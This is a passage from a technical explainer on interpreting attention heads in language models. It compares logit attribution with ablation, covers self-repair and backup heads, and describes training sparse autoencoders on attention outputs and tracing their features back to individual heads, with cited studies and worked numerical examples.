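To test whether the layer 2 heads write in that direction because of head 0.2's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input that the six heads use to compute their value vectors and left the rest of the model's computation alone. This is path patching with a zero replacement. With this change, the ratio after layer 2 was 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the later heads reading what head 0.2 wrote.

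They then measured how the erasure affects attribution, using the difference between the logits of the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 texts. They compared head 0.2's contribution with the part of the six heads' contributions that came from reading head 0.2's output. The correlation was −0.70 and the slope of the fitted line was −0.61, so the erasing heads removed about 0.6 logits on average for every logit attributed to head 0.2.

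Finally, they constructed prompts on which attribution would mislead. They picked four tokens whose unembedding directions line up with head 0.2's output, including "bottom" and "Church", and wrote a prompt that each token would naturally complete. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" was 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and attribution gave head 0.2 substantial credit. They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its attribution stayed about the same, so the head wasn't using the cupboard sentence to work out the answer. The contributions of four other heads with high attributions changed a lot under the same test.

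The prompts show a slightly different problem from erasure. A head that writes nearly the same vector on every text will get credit whenever the right answer lies in that direction, whether or not a later head erases it. Janiak and colleagues recommend adding activation patching and testing prompts with different correct answers, since a constant contribution cancels out in the average. Comparing mean ablation with zero ablation is also informative, because only zero ablation would remove a constant contribution.

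This was one head in a very small model, but larger models also cancel some of their own output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these outputs tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two output vectors have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first wrote. The effect was absent in GPT-2, so the many studies of that model may understate how common cancellation is in other models.

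It is less clear how much this distorts the attributions of individual heads, because Patrawala and colleagues measured whole layers. The cancellation was also strongest in the first two-thirds of each model, while the heads with the largest direct contributions are often in the last third.

### Indirect effects

A head can also have a large effect on the output while contributing almost nothing directly to the logits. The heads that detect the repeated name in the indirect object identification task are one example. McGrath and colleagues also found that, in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, ablating early attention layers had large total effects on factual prompts even though these layers had almost no direct effect.

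For such heads, the list of tokens their output promotes can be meaningless. Early layers write information for later layers to use, and the unembedding may not be able to translate it into words. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) replaces the model's unembedding with a translation trained to better match the model's final output. This can make intermediate states more readable, but the result is no longer a direct contribution, because the translation may include what later layers usually do with the information.

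A low attribution together with a large ablation effect is a sign of an indirect effect. Path patching can then locate the effect. We change only what one later component reads from the head and see whether the prediction changes. If the change matters only when it enters another head's queries, the first head helps determine where the second one attends. If it matters when it enters the value vectors, the first head supplies information that the second one passes on.

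### Self-repair

The opposite pattern, a high attribution with a small ablation effect, often comes from self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues ran their Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. They had expected it to lower the logit by at least that much, because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

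In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less after an ablation. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so self-repair can't simply be an adaptation to dropout.

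Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in individual heads and on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, resample ablated each head in turn, and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on the correct token. If an ablation removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

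Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, across several model families, but the amount varied enormously from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. This variation rules out a fixed correction, such as assuming that the effect of ablation is always 30 per cent of the direct effect.

Some of this repair occurs because erasure stops when the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible varied between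 prompts, so it's difficult to make a fixed list.

Other repair comes from heads that can perform the same function. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main name mover heads from GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they froze the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backup heads caused some of the repair.

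Gong and colleagues find backup heads without knowing them in advance. They ablate each head other than the main ones twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. Ablating a backup has a larger effect in the second test. The method ranked a known backup above another head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. However, a researcher has to choose which main heads to remove.

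Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups become active when another component fails. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false, and gradually varied the signal from the one or two neurons that contribute most to the verdict. They selected later components that write words related to truth or falsehood. Of the 81 that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contributions roughly in proportion to it, and 52 of these moved in the opposite direction. On their account, these components always oppose the signal, and ablating it only reduces their opposition. The responses were roughly proportional only within the normal range of activations and levelled off well beyond it, so the relationship doesn't extend to very drastic ablations. Still, Gong and colleagues' backups already contributed 0.57 logits before the ablation, so as a group they weren't completely inactive.

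Self-repair may also shrink as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models. When the ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits in the smallest model (410 million parameters) but only about 0.12 in the largest (12 billion). Ablation might therefore agree better with attribution in large models, although this evidence comes from a single task and older models.

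### When the normalisation scale changes

Even in the last layer, where no later component can respond, the effect of an ablation may differ from the attribution because the final normalisation scale changes. Rushing and Nanda show that, if nothing else responds, the change in a logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

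where $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the scales before and after the ablation. Removing a head usually makes the final vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow.

A small change in scale can affect a logit much more than a logit difference, which is another reason to work with differences. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. If we instead measure a logit difference of 3, to which the head also contributes 0.5, the first term is 0.06 and the difference falls by 0.45, much closer to the attribution.

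Rushing and Nanda estimate that the change in scale makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough because self-repair is so noisy. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scale shrank in 91 per cent of cases under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though that head had been contributing to it.

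Ahmad and colleagues found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in their experiments. This may be compatible with Rushing and Nanda's result, because the two studies used different methods. Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads and measured single logits. Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between logits, and they swapped a neuron's activation for its value on the opposite statement, which does not necessarily shorten the final vector.

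Holding the scale fixed is therefore most misleading when we predict how a single large logit will change after we remove either a head whose output makes up much of the final vector or many heads at once. It is harmless when we are only dividing up the logits of the original run. To see whether the scale explains a disagreement between the prediction and the ablation, we can repeat the ablation with the original scale frozen.

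### Fitting gates to all the heads at once

Self-repair makes it hard to judge heads one at a time, because a head's importance depends on which others are present. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's z vector by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It freezes the model's weights and adjusts all the gates together to make the model predict the right text for a task.

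Many gates don't affect the task, so their final values would otherwise be arbitrary. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, with a slight pressure toward 1 (open) the first time and toward 0 (closed) the second. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays open both times, and interferes with it if the gate closes both times. If the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant. The method needs no matched prompts, so it works on open-ended problems where activation patching is impractical.

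They tested it on four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, using tasks in mathematics, syntax and common sense. Turning off the heads with the highest facilitation scores made the correct text less likely, and turning off those with the highest interference scores made it more likely. But many heads changed roles when Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting with different random seeds. Across the tasks, 84 per cent of heads facilitated or interfered in at least one of ten runs. In the syntax task, fewer than 2 per cent of heads in any model facilitated in every run, compared with 18 to 38 per cent in mathematics.

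This suggests that several different sets of heads can support the same behavior, as we would expect if heads can replace one another. A head that facilitates in every run is a good candidate for closer study. One that does so in only a single run may have a backup, so we shouldn't call it essential. However, the gates show only whether a head helps with a task, not whether its effect is direct or indirect, or what it writes.

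### What to do when attribution and ablation conflict

An attribution describes what a head contributed in one run, while an ablation measures what changes without that contribution. When labeling a head by its output, it makes sense to start with the attribution and then use interventions to check whether it is misleading.

1. **Make the two measurements comparable.** Use the same prompts and the same logit difference, and freeze the normalisation scale. Compare the ablation with the change in the head's direct contribution, since a mean or resampled output may have a contribution of its own. If the conflict disappears, there is no need to look for self-repair.

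2. **If the attribution is high and the ablation effect is low,** feed the head unrelated text. If its contribution hardly changes, don't base a label on it. Otherwise, compare the later components' contributions before and after the ablation. When a negative contribution shrinks, use path patching to check whether that component was reading the head's output and cancelling it. If so, label the head by what remains after the cancellation. When positive contributions from other heads grow instead, keep the attribution as a description of what the head writes, but don't call the head necessary.

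3. **If the attribution is low and the ablation effect is high,** repeat the test with resample ablation in case zero ablation has pushed the model into an unnatural state. If the effect remains, use path patching to find which later components read the head's output. The label should describe what the head supplies to them, and the tokens it appears to promote through the unembedding are poor evidence.

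4. **If removing the head changes the logit in the opposite direction to the one its attribution predicts,** leave the label provisional. Excessive self-repair can cause this, and so can a harmful indirect effect that outweighs a helpful direct one. Freezing the later components at their original outputs, one at a time, shows which of them reverses the sign.

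## Training a sparse autoencoder on attention outputs

Projecting a head's output onto the unembedding only works well for information that corresponds to particular tokens. The heads that detect a repeated name, for example, pass on information that no token expresses. A head can also write several things at once. If its output shows that the subject is plural, that the sentence is a question and that the text is about pets, the projection may give high scores to "are", "?" and "puppy" together. We can't tell from the resulting list of about 50,000 scores that three separate pieces of information produced it.

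A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions from examples and rebuilds each attention output as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction is called a feature, and its weight in the sum is the feature's activation. Researchers hope each feature will represent one recognizable thing, such as that a sentence is a question.

The dictionary has far more features than the vector has dimensions because the superposition hypothesis holds that models store more features than they have dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. These interfere little with one another if only a few are in use at a time. The hypothesis is still disputed, and a successful SAE doesn't directly test it, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dimensional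 Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

Let $x$ be the attention vector at one position. The encoder computes an activation for every feature, and the decoder adds up the feature directions $d_i$ with those activations as weights:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b .$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is never perfect, and the remainder is the error term, $\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$. When researchers ablate a single feature inside the model, they usually add the error term back so that the measured effect doesn't include the damage from an imperfect reconstruction.

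Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where the first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, penalizes activation. Suppose $x$ is (3.1, 3.9) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). We could rebuild $x$ exactly from the first two directions with activations of 3.1 and 3.9, which add up to 7. We could also use the third direction alone with an activation of 5, for a squared error of 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exact solution costs 0.70 and the approximate one costs 0.52, so training favors the single feature.

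The decoder directions are all constrained to have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

The L1 penalty also makes activations too small, since it lowers the activation of every feature, including those that are clearly present. Newer designs avoid this by controlling the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes any activation below it. Its training loss penalizes the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations, so the number can vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes it.

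### Which vector to train on

Researchers can train an SAE on the concatenated z vectors of all the heads in an attention layer, on the layer's output after the output matrix $W_O$, or on the activations of a single head.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) trains SAEs on the joined z vectors of all the heads in a layer. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, so the joined vector has 768 dimensions. Every coordinate belongs to a known head, so we can split a feature's direction into one slice per head and see which heads it involves. The SAE can also represent a feature that several heads write jointly. To find which tokens a feature promotes, we multiply its direction by $W_O$ and then by the unembedding.

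In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained on the layer's output instead. The layer adds this vector to the residual stream, so its features are easier to compare with those of other components that write to the stream. But the vector is already a sum of the heads' outputs, so we can no longer divide a feature's direction among the heads by its coordinates.

Kissane and colleagues expected SAEs trained on z vectors and on the layer's output to learn the same features, because one vector is a linear transformation of the other. This would hold exactly if $W_O$ preserved lengths and angles, but in practice it shrinks some directions much more than others. Training on z vectors penalizes all errors of the same size equally, even though errors in strongly shrunken directions hardly reach the rest of the model. Training on the layer's output corrects this but loses the link to individual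 heads.

Training on one head at a time makes that link automatic. Makelov, Lange and Nanda did this for heads in the indirect object identification circuit in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). This approach suits a study of a few known heads, but covering GPT-2 small would require 144 dictionaries instead of 12. A feature that several heads write together would also be split across dictionaries.

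### Measuring the quality of a dictionary

Researchers usually report three measures. The first, L0, is the average number of features active on an input. A lower L0 leaves fewer features to inspect at each position but usually makes the reconstruction worse.

Loss recovered measures how well the reconstruction works as a substitute for the original. A language model's loss is the average negative log probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. We run the model normally, then with the reconstruction in place of the attention vector, then with zeros in its place, and calculate

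$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}.$$

If the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.1 with the SAE's reconstruction and 3.5 with the attention output set to zero, the SAE recovers 80 per cent of the loss added by zero ablation. A high percentage can mean either that the reconstruction is accurate or that zero ablation is very damaging. Kissane and colleagues accept that zero ablation may be too harsh a baseline, and they recommend reporting the raw losses too. The percentage is also a poor way to compare dictionaries from different parts of a model, because zeroing the whole residual stream does far more damage than zeroing one attention layer.

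Lieberum and colleagues report the raw increase in loss and the fraction of the vector's variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Their attention and residual stream dictionaries had roughly similar unexplained variance, but the residual stream dictionaries raised the loss more. They suggest this is because a single attention layer supplies only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is small relative to the whole stream.

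The last measure is the share of features that people judge interpretable. In the Kissane paper, two authors rated about 30 randomly chosen features per layer. For each feature, they looked at the 20 texts that activated it most, random texts that activated it less, the tokens it promoted, and the heads and source positions involved. They called a feature interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the random ones. They left out dead features, which didn't activate on any of 100,000 inputs.

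### Results for three models

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 small, on the second layer of the two-layer model GELU-2L, and on one layer of Gemma-2B. The table shows 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
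| GPT-2 small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
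| GPT-2 small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% | 65–94% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

With only 30 features per layer, most differences between layers could be due to chance. The gap between layers 4 and 8 of GPT-2 small is too wide to be due to chance, so at least some later layers probably have features that are harder to interpret. The GPT-2 small average of 80 per cent is more reliable because it covers about 360 features, giving a sampling error of about four percentage points either way.

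None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the raters, who were judging their own method. Kissane and colleagues expect errors in both directions, since a rater may see a single pattern in a feature that has several roles or miss an abstract pattern.

The Gemma-2B dictionary did worse on all three measures than most of the others, but it is hard to tell whether the model's size is the reason, because the dictionary covers only one layer and Kissane and colleagues trained it with a different loss function. All of the training texts were only 128 tokens long, so none of the dictionaries could learn a feature that depends on information from more than 128 tokens back.

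### Induction, local context and high-level context

Three families of features appeared in all of the models. One family, induction features, predicts that a sequence will repeat. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of these features, each for a particular next token. They knew of none in dictionaries trained on MLPs and suggested that induction features may be unique to attention.

Local context features are active over a short stretch of text with a clear end. For example, one feature is active inside a question and promotes the question mark. High-level context features describe a longer passage with no obvious end, such as a text about pets.

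All three kinds depend on information from earlier in the text, as we would expect of features from attention layers. GPT-2 small also had features that predict a name from the context, continue a sequence such as "15, 16", detect a repeated token or suppress a word that has already appeared. Kissane and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. Earlier studies had already described heads with several of these roles, so raters may also have found these features easier to recognize.

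### Testing the "board" feature

A feature's top examples can suggest a label that is too broad or too narrow. Kissane and colleagues checked in detail the label of one GELU-2L feature, which seemed to mean "'board' is next by induction". If a text contains "black" followed by "board", the feature should be active when "black" appears again.

They wrote a simple program, called a proxy, to find this pattern in text. They used it to test whether the pattern is present whenever the feature is active (specificity) and whether the feature is active whenever the pattern is present (sensitivity).

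The "board" induction feature was highly specific when it activated strongly but had many false positives when it activated weakly. Some of these were looser cases of "board" induction that the program didn't catch. Others may reflect the size of the dictionary, since about 16,000 features can't include an induction feature for each of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The SAE may represent missing features by combining several of the ones it has. Superposition would also cause some weak activation on unrelated text.

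In a million tokens, the program found the pattern 68 times when the feature was inactive. Kissane and colleagues read all 68 cases and concluded that "board" wasn't a sensible prediction in any of them, often because the text repeated a stronger sequence that predicted another token. Whether 68 is a low count depends on how often the pattern occurs in a million tokens. Researchers can also defend almost any label by explaining its exceptions after seeing them. But here the explanation supports an output-based label, because the feature tracks whether "board" is a good prediction more closely than it tracks the literal pattern.

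They also tested two alternative labels. If the feature detected induction in general, it would be active throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it was active only where "board" was the next token in the repeat. If it simply meant "the next token is 'board'", it would be active after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model confidently predicted "board". It was inactive there, but became active when they added an earlier mention of a chalk board to the sentence.

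### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

Inspecting features one by one doesn't show whether the dictionary as a whole captures what the model uses. The indirect object identification circuit allows a stricter test because we already know much of what its heads pass on.

The original 2022 study left unclear how the circuit tracks the repeated name's position. Kissane and colleagues ablated the features of layer 5 one at a time and found three that clearly mattered. These seemed to record whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and", as in "John and Mary".

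They then tested this idea without using the SAE. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93 per cent of the logit difference, measured relative to zero ablation. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", 43 per cent survived. The model therefore uses the repeated name's position relative to "and", a feature they found through the SAE and for which the vocabulary has no token.

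Makelov and colleagues tested SAEs on the same circuit more systematically by comparing them with a supervised dictionary. To build the dictionary, they described each prompt by the receiver's name, the giver's name and the order of the two, and calculated one feature for each possible value. For example, the feature for "the receiver is Mary" is the average activation over prompts in which Mary is the receiver minus the average over all prompts. Each activation is roughly the overall average plus the three features that match its prompt.

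This dictionary makes it easy to edit what a head writes. To change the receiver from Mary to John, we subtract one feature and add another. Makelov and colleagues counted an edit as correct if the model then predicted the same token as it did when they inserted the activation from a real prompt with that change. Edits to the receiver's name and the order of the names using the supervised dictionary were correct more than 80 per cent of the time.

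In the 2024 preprint, SAEs did much worse. Those trained only on prompts from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the receiver, but this required altering more features. With SAEs trained on ordinary web text, a clear effect often required changing 32 or more features. These SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on the task with random, fixed decoder directions. Yet many of the features active on these prompts had clear interpretations, so interpretable features don't guarantee precise control.

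Makelov and colleagues also noticed two ways in which training can go wrong. The first, which they call occlusion, appeared in the queries of one name mover head. These queries carry both names, and both affected the prediction, but the SAEs found features for many receivers and few givers. The receiver's features were slightly larger in magnitude, and when Makelov and colleagues artificially shrank them, more features for givers appeared. The second problem is over-splitting, in which an SAE divides a simple two-way distinction into many features without clear meanings.

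The revised version of the paper, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), reports better results. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary while changing only two features per edit. Gated SAEs, another recent design, also came close, but less so. Much of the earlier failure was therefore due to the older design with the L1 penalty. However, both kinds of SAE were trained only on prompts from the task, and the TopK versions used three active features per activation, the same number as the supervised dictionary. Public dictionaries are trained on general text, and the original design still did worse when trained that way.

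### Public dictionaries

Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of computation. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that Gemma Scope took more than 20 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Many researchers therefore start from SAEs that others have released.

| Dictionaries | Model | Attention layers | Training site | Features per layer | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 small | all 12 | joined z vectors | 24,576 (49,152 in layers 5 and 7) | L1 penalty |
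| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | joined z vectors | about 16,000 or 66,000 | JumpReLU |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | joined z vectors | about 16,000 or 131,000 | JumpReLU |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | all 32 | layer output | about 33,000 or 131,000 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |

The two larger collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, also cover the MLPs and the residual stream. They use different training sites for attention, so Llama Scope's attention features don't come divided by head as Gemma Scope's do.

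### Dead features and the shape of attention outputs

Large dictionaries often contain many dead features, which never activate. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the features in a dictionary of a million were dead. Dead features waste memory and computation, though they don't make the remaining features wrong. They are also left out of the share judged interpretable, so that share can be high even when most of the dictionary is unused.

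Wang, Ge and colleagues link the problem to the shape of attention outputs, which vary mainly within a limited part of the residual stream. They measured this using the effective rank. We take the singular values of a large set of activations, which describe how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and divide them by their sum to get proportions $p_k$. The effective rank is

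$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

Effective rank measures how many directions the variation in a set of activations is spread over. If the variation is spread equally over two directions, the effective rank is 2, however many dimensions the space has. The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60 per cent of the number of dimensions, compared with around 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This pattern held across layers and in the GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 families. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39 per cent of the dimensions were enough to recover 99 per cent of the loss for attention outputs, whereas MLP outputs needed 95 per cent.

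Much of this compression comes from $W_O$. Each head writes into its own small subspace of the residual stream, and these subspaces overlap, so together they span fewer dimensions than the sum of their individual dimensions. SAEs trained on z vectors might therefore have fewer dead features, though this is only an inference from the compression.

The Llama Scope SAEs trained on activations with a lower effective rank, including those for every attention layer, had more dead features. He et al. had written that dead features were "rarely an issue" in their SAEs, which may have been true of the collection overall but hidden a problem with the attention SAEs.

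An SAE's features normally start in random directions, many of which lie largely in parts of the space where attention outputs hardly vary. These features may activate too weakly to reach the top $k$, and so never receive the updates that would improve them. Wang, Ge and colleagues instead start all the features inside the subspace where the activations vary most. They also use SparseAdam, a training algorithm that updates a feature only when its gradient is nonzero. Together, these changes cut dead features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent in the million-feature dictionary and gave the lowest reconstruction error of the methods tested at that size.

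Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that the low rank of attention outputs is a key cause of dead features, but they acknowledge that their evidence is a strong correlation and that the causal mechanism is unresolved. Their comparisons also show that the number of dead features is a poor measure of quality on its own. An older remedy, which adds a term to the loss to push inactive features back into use, left fewer dead features at very large sizes than the new starting directions did without SparseAdam. However, its reconstructions were worse, so many of the revived features contributed little.

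*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers another explanation for dead features, one that isn't specific to attention. With identical settings, SAEs had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72 per cent on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. The paper attributes this to dimensions with extreme values, which can shift the average activation far from zero. Features that point away from the average then start out inactive on every input. Effective rank doesn't reflect this shift, because Wang, Ge and colleagues subtract the average before calculating it. When an attention dictionary has many dead features, the average activation is therefore worth checking as well as the rank.

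## Tracing features back to individual heads

An SAE trained on a layer's joined z vectors gives features for the layer as a whole. To describe one head by what it writes, we need to know which of those features come from that head. Kissane and colleagues use two methods. Weight-based head attribution finds this from the SAE's decoder weights, without running the model on any text. Direct feature attribution calculates each head's contribution to a feature's activation on one prompt.

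### Weight-based head attribution

The decoder direction $d_n$ of feature $n$ consists of one slice per head, laid end to end. The slice $d_{n,k}$ is what the SAE adds to its reconstruction of head $k$'s z vector for each unit of the feature's activation. The method divides the length of this slice by the sum of the lengths of all $H$ slices:

$$\text{share}_{n,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{n,k}\rVert}{\sum_{m=1}^{H}\lVert d_{n,m}\rVert}.$$

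Suppose a layer has three heads, A, B and C, and a feature's slices for these heads have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The lengths add up to 1.4, so their shares are 57, 43 and 0 per cent.

The exact percentages depend on the somewhat arbitrary choice to use lengths rather than squared lengths. Squared lengths would be just as natural, because they add up to the squared length of the whole direction (0.64 + 0.36 = 1), and they would give shares of 64 and 36 per cent. Unsquared lengths give short slices larger shares, which matters in a layer with many heads. For one feature in layer 2 of GPT-2 small, which activates just after the name "Dave", the highest share of any head is only 18 per cent.

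The slices also describe z vectors before the output matrix $W_O$ maps them into the residual stream, and $W_O$ can change the slices' relative lengths. If it shortens head A's slice from 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves head B's at 0.6, head B has the larger share. We can correct for this by multiplying each slice by its own head's block of $W_O$ before measuring its length.

Kissane and colleagues tested the method on GELU-2L, in which head 1.6 is an induction head. They selected the 586 features for which this head's share was at least 60 per cent, then found the token that each feature promotes most. In samples of 200 texts containing that token, 450 of the 586 features behaved like induction features for it more than 60 per cent of the time. Only 3 of 500 features with a share below 10 per cent did so. High shares therefore identify the right features for a head with a clear role, but the test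 provides little evidence about features whose weights are spread more evenly across heads.

### Direct feature attribution

The SAE's encoder computes a feature's activation from the dot product of the joined z vectors with an encoder vector, $w_n$. We can cut both vectors into one slice per head, so the dot product becomes a sum over heads:

$$f_n^{\text{pre}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} w_{n,k}\cdot z_k .$$

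The heads' contributions sum to the feature's value before the bias and ReLU. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so whenever the feature is active, its activation equals this sum plus the bias.

Each z vector is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a head's contribution splits further by source position. With the attention pattern fixed, the contribution of head $k$ from source $j$ to the feature at destination $i$ is

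$$A^{k}_{ij}\,\big(w_{n,k}\cdot v^{k}_{j}\big).$$

Suppose the feature with shares of 57 and 43 per cent represents "inside a question that starts with 'Which'". On one prompt, the three heads contribute 2.4, −0.4 and 0, for a total of 2.0. The split by source might look like this:

| Head | Weight-based share | From "Which" | From all other tokens | Total on this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
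| B | 43% | 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| C | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All heads | 100% | 3.3 | −1.3 | 2.0 |

Head B's direct contribution to the feature is negative on this prompt, although the weights attribute 43 per cent of the feature to it. These results are compatible because a slice's length has no sign and is the same for every prompt, while the direct contribution depends on what the head wrote on this one. The methods also use different halves of the SAE. The encoder detects the feature and the decoder rebuilds the vector, so they may rely on the heads to different degrees even on average. The split by source shows that head B passes on some evidence of "Which", but the contributions from other tokens outweigh it.

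### Choosing between the two methods

Weight-based attribution is better for searching because it can rank tens of thousands of features for every head in seconds. The top-ranked features deserve a closer look. Claims about a particular prompt should instead rest on direct feature attribution, which gives the sign and size of each head's contribution and the tokens it came from.

To find out which heads usually produce a feature, we can run direct feature attribution on a large sample of text. Kissane and colleagues did this over ten million tokens and calculated how much of the variance in a feature's activation each head explains. Head 1.6 explained 94 per cent for the "board" induction feature. For a "Which" question feature in the same model, three heads each explained more than 10 per cent. When they summed the contributions by source token, "Which" tokens explained more than half of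 that feature's variance, and more than 95 per cent when its activation was above 2.

Neither method shows whether the model depends on the head. Both explain the activation of a feature that only the SAE computes, so a claim about the model's behavior still requires an ablation.

Direct feature attribution also takes the attention pattern as given, which can hide much of a token's influence. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a feature that predicts "English" after "speaks" if the text has mentioned a Canadian city, but not if the city is Montreal. Suppose a head gives "Vancouver" a weight of 0.8 and the dot product there is 5, for a contribution of 4. We then add "Montreal", which gets a weight of 0.5 with a dot product of −1, and the weight on "Vancouver" falls to 0.3. The total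 is now 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, a drop of 3. Direct feature attribution assigns only −0.5 to "Montreal", because the other 2.5 of the drop comes from the reduced attention to "Vancouver".

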